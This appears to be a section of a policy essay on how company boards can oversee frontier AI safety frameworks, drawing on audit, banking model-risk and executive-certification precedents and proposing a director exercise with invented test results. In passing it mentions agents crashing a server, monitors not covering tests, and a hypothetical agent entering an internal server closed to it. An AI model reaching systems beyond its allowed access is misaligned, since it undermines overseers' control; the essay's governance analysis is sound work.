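Embedded evaluation can become a formality if the company chooses comfortable subjects and renews the contracts of agreeable assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Allowing time to repair a security flaw is sensible, but it is more concerning that the company under examination chose the subjects.

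The directors may learn little from even a critical evaluation if they read only the public version. They would learn more if evaluators had to send them the full report at the same time as management, including employees' unconfirmed remarks, marked as unconfirmed.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework requires, not whether those requirements are good enough. Homewood and colleagues think independent reviews would probably make companies follow their frameworks more closely, and would give boards information that management may have missed. G42 and Anthropic had both committed to such reviews by May 2025, and Anthropic's is yearly.

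The reviewer first has to turn the framework's promises into measurable controls. Suppose a company promises in its framework to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. Keeping that promise might require two named employees to oversee the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls and records any that the company has not carried out.

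Turning the framework's commitments into specific criteria is a good remedy for vague triggers, because somebody has to decide what a vague sentence requires before a reviewer can check it. Reviewers could instead grade the company on the original wording, which takes less work but leaves much more to interpretation. A third method is to grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, usually with the third level as the target.

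The reviewer's findings depend on what evidence the company lets it see. Homewood and colleagues divide that evidence into four levels, and earlier cases show the kind of fact a reviewer might find at each.

| Level | Examples of evidence | What a reviewer might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Who has the right to approve a release |
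| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, process documents | Which GPT-4 enhancements the Deployment Safety Board had approved |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, following a task from start to finish | That agents crashed a server three days before testing resumed |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools | That OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover those tests |

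No single type of firm is ideal for the job, so the paper suggests combining two. The large accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets but have little experience with advanced AI, while METR and Apollo have roughly the opposite strengths.

The evidence on audits comes mostly from other industries. Research that Homewood and colleagues cite found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not reported to senior management. But auditors also want to keep large clients, which can make them lenient.

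The paper's "minimalist" option shows how a review could lose its value. An accounting firm would read organisation charts and similar documents and grade the company against the framework's own wording. The company would announce the review and would not have to delay anything. Such a review could be honest and still tell a director almost nothing. In the most comprehensive version, the reviewer would see technical evidence every year, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

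#### An auditor on the payroll

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies also need their own auditors. Under a common model of risk management, the people doing the work form a first line of defence, specialists who monitor them form a second, and internal auditors form a third that reports to the board. The auditors check whether the other two lines follow the rules, as a compliance review would, and also whether those lines are adequate.

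Internal auditors are present all year and can follow up on management's promises. But they are also employees, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them. He adds that audit causes friction, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. This last limit is serious in AI, where even specialists disagree about which practices work.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how much technical access auditors need, how often they should report, and whether to hire from outside. Outside auditors may be more independent, but the company has to trust more people with its secrets.

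### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a longer history of approving technical work that directors cannot easily judge. Banks use mathematical models to estimate losses and set prices, and a bad model can cost billions. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing the risk from these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

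Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on reviewers having the right incentives, enough competence to understand the model, and enough influence to get their objections acted on. Incentives are stronger when reviewers are separate from the people who build the model and are paid in a way that rewards finding faults. The Boeing engineer who asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single failed sensor was competent but lacked influence. QinetiQ may have had influence, since the ministry wanted its agreement, but it had not read the reports.

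In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk on a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which cut the measured risk by about half. The bank went on to lose more than $6 billion on the trades, an episode known as the London Whale. JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The reviewers had done only limited testing against past results, and some evidence suggested they had rushed under pressure from the business.

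JPMorgan had an independent review group, so it formally satisfied the principle. This one failure doesn't show that independent review is a bad idea, since the public rarely hears about models that reviewers stop. But it does suggest that directors should be curious when a new method makes a risk look much smaller just as the business needs it to. Anthropic's board had a similar reason to be curious about version 2.2, which narrowed a security standard eight days before the company first had to apply it.

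### Signing in one's own name

Other rules in finance are meant to penalize a particular person for ignorance. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Executives therefore have a reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers.

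A board that relies on management's assurances faces a problem close to one that arose at TSB, a British bank. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure that TSB got sufficient assurance from its main supplier about the supplier's readiness. He had received assurances but had not done enough to test them.

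In the authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the regulator was asking firms it supervises about its own scheme. Fines on individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. The requirement to evaluate controls is important because executives who certify only what they know have a reason to avoid learning about problems. Executives who wilfully certify a false report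 can face up to 20 years in prison.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak. The act's costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, though they declined over time.

Certification can become a chain of signatures, in which the chief executive signs because ten subordinates have each signed for their own part. A prosecution can also fail. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of the company's finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

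An equivalent for AI would be a signed statement from a named executive to the board before each major release. It might confirm that the executive had read the test results, knew which thresholds the model was approaching, and had told the directors about every incident that could affect the decision. This would be harder to certify honestly than a set of accounts, because accounting methods are more settled than methods for testing AI. It would also work badly if the executive could be punished only for what he knew, because he would then have a reason not to look for problems. The statement would therefore need to describe the search for problems as well as the result.

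### Three invented results before one vote

None of these designs checks whether the directors understand what they are approving. A simple exercise could check this, but no AI company appears to use it, so the example below is hypothetical.

Each director gets the framework's text and three invented test results. For each result, the director, working alone, writes down which clause applies, what must happen and by when. The drafters have already answered the same questions, also working alone. The board compares the two sets of answers before it votes on the framework.

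The cyberattack threshold here is taken from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Roughly, the High level covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical level covers zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in hardened systems. The answers below are one plausible reading.

| Invented result | Which clause applies? | What must happen? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model carries out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended networks but cannot break into hardened ones. OpenAI wants 300 engineers to use it. | High | Strong security controls, and protections against a misbehaving model if this counts as large-scale use | Before large-scale use begins |
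| Researchers choose the targets, and a model builds working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without help. None of the flaws is severe. | At least High; Critical depends on the meaning of "all severity levels" | If Critical, OpenAI halts development until it has specified Critical safeguards | On the finding, with no deadline for making one |
| During a test, an agent gets into an internal server that should have been closed to it. Its scores are below the level that would suggest High. | Probably neither threshold | Staff investigate the alert, and stop the process if they cannot show that it is a false alarm | Within 30 minutes |

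The first result looks easy. If the directors and drafters disagree about it, it will probably be over whether use by 300 engineers counts as "large-scale", and the drafters can settle that by specifying a number.

The second has a real counterpart. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported uncertainty over whether the exploits met the "all severity levels" requirement. On one possible reading, a model would have to show a more severe kind of attack, such as taking deep control of an operating system. The choice of reading determines whether development must halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain the threshold in much more detail. A board that had tried this exercise in 2025 could have asked for that explanation a year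 earlier.

The third result tests scope. The 30-minute limit comes from monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*), not from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's other framework covers unreleased models only "in some cases". A director who answers "Critical, halt everything" learns that the document does not cover the event that worries her most. A director who asks when the SSC would hear about the event finds another gap, because neither framework sets a deadline for telling it.

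#### Reading the disagreements

The pattern of the answers matters more than anyone's score. If the directors agree with each other but not with the drafters, the text probably misleads an ordinary reader. If the directors disagree with each other, the text may be vague or they may not have read it, and a short conversation should reveal which. The most worrying outcome is that the drafters disagree among themselves, because then the company has not yet agreed on what the trigger is.

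Agreement on one result is weak evidence of understanding, because a director who guesses among the three possible answers to the first question (neither, High or Critical) will match the drafters a third of the time. The chance of matching them on all three results by guessing is about 4% (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). Full agreement would therefore be decent evidence that the director had understood the thresholds, though not that the thresholds were set at the right level.

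The exercise would have been useful before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI's drafters had worked through a hypothetical model with a High cyber rating and uncertain autonomy, they would have had to decide whether it required safeguards, months before a watchdog publicly asked the same question.

This exercise also works for amendments, because directors can answer the same questions under the old text and the new one. For Anthropic's version 2.2, the hypothetical result might have been that a skilled employee, acting alone, could steal a model's weights. A director who wrote different answers for the two texts would have been less likely to see the change as minor.

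Drafters could choose easy examples or brief the directors on the expected answers, so someone outside the drafting team should write new examples each time, preferably an evaluator who has seen real results that were hard to classify. Nobody has tested whether the exercise improves decisions. But it would take perhaps two hours, and the directors would not need access to anything secret because the results are invented.

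### Delay, leaks and directors who start to manage

The main drawback of the cheaper designs is delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic managed safety risks could put them on different release timelines, just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that waits for a dissent report or an outside review may release after a competitor. Some of this delay can be avoided if reviewers start during training instead of the week before release. The remaining delay is intentional, because a reviewer who can never delay a release has little influence.

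Leaks are a reasonable concern because evaluators and auditors may see security weaknesses, training methods or even the weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for two decades, but the theft of one advanced model could do more harm than all of them. Companies can make reviewers work in secure rooms, log the files they open and divide sensitive material among them, though each precaution makes it a little harder for a reviewer to see how everything fits together. Reviewers may also improve security by finding a weakness before an attacker does.

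Capture is harder to prevent because so few people are qualified. The same organisations test models, advise companies and hire from them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be independent, but a board should know about such an approach before relying on its work. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has also endorsed a California bill, AB 1405, that would set independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open*). The ratifying body could go further by choosing and paying the assessors itself.

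Better-informed directors may also start to do management's job. A committee that suggests a safeguard and helps revise it before approving it is partly approving its own work, and may be slow to admit that the safeguard has failed. Personal liability makes this involvement more likely, since a director who could be punished for a bad decision will want to help make it. Executives may respond by telling the board less.

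There is no clean boundary between reviewing a framework and writing it, but directors can usually demand a clearer trigger, more evidence or a later date without designing the test or the safeguard. A director whose wording ends up in the framework should not write the next set of invented results.
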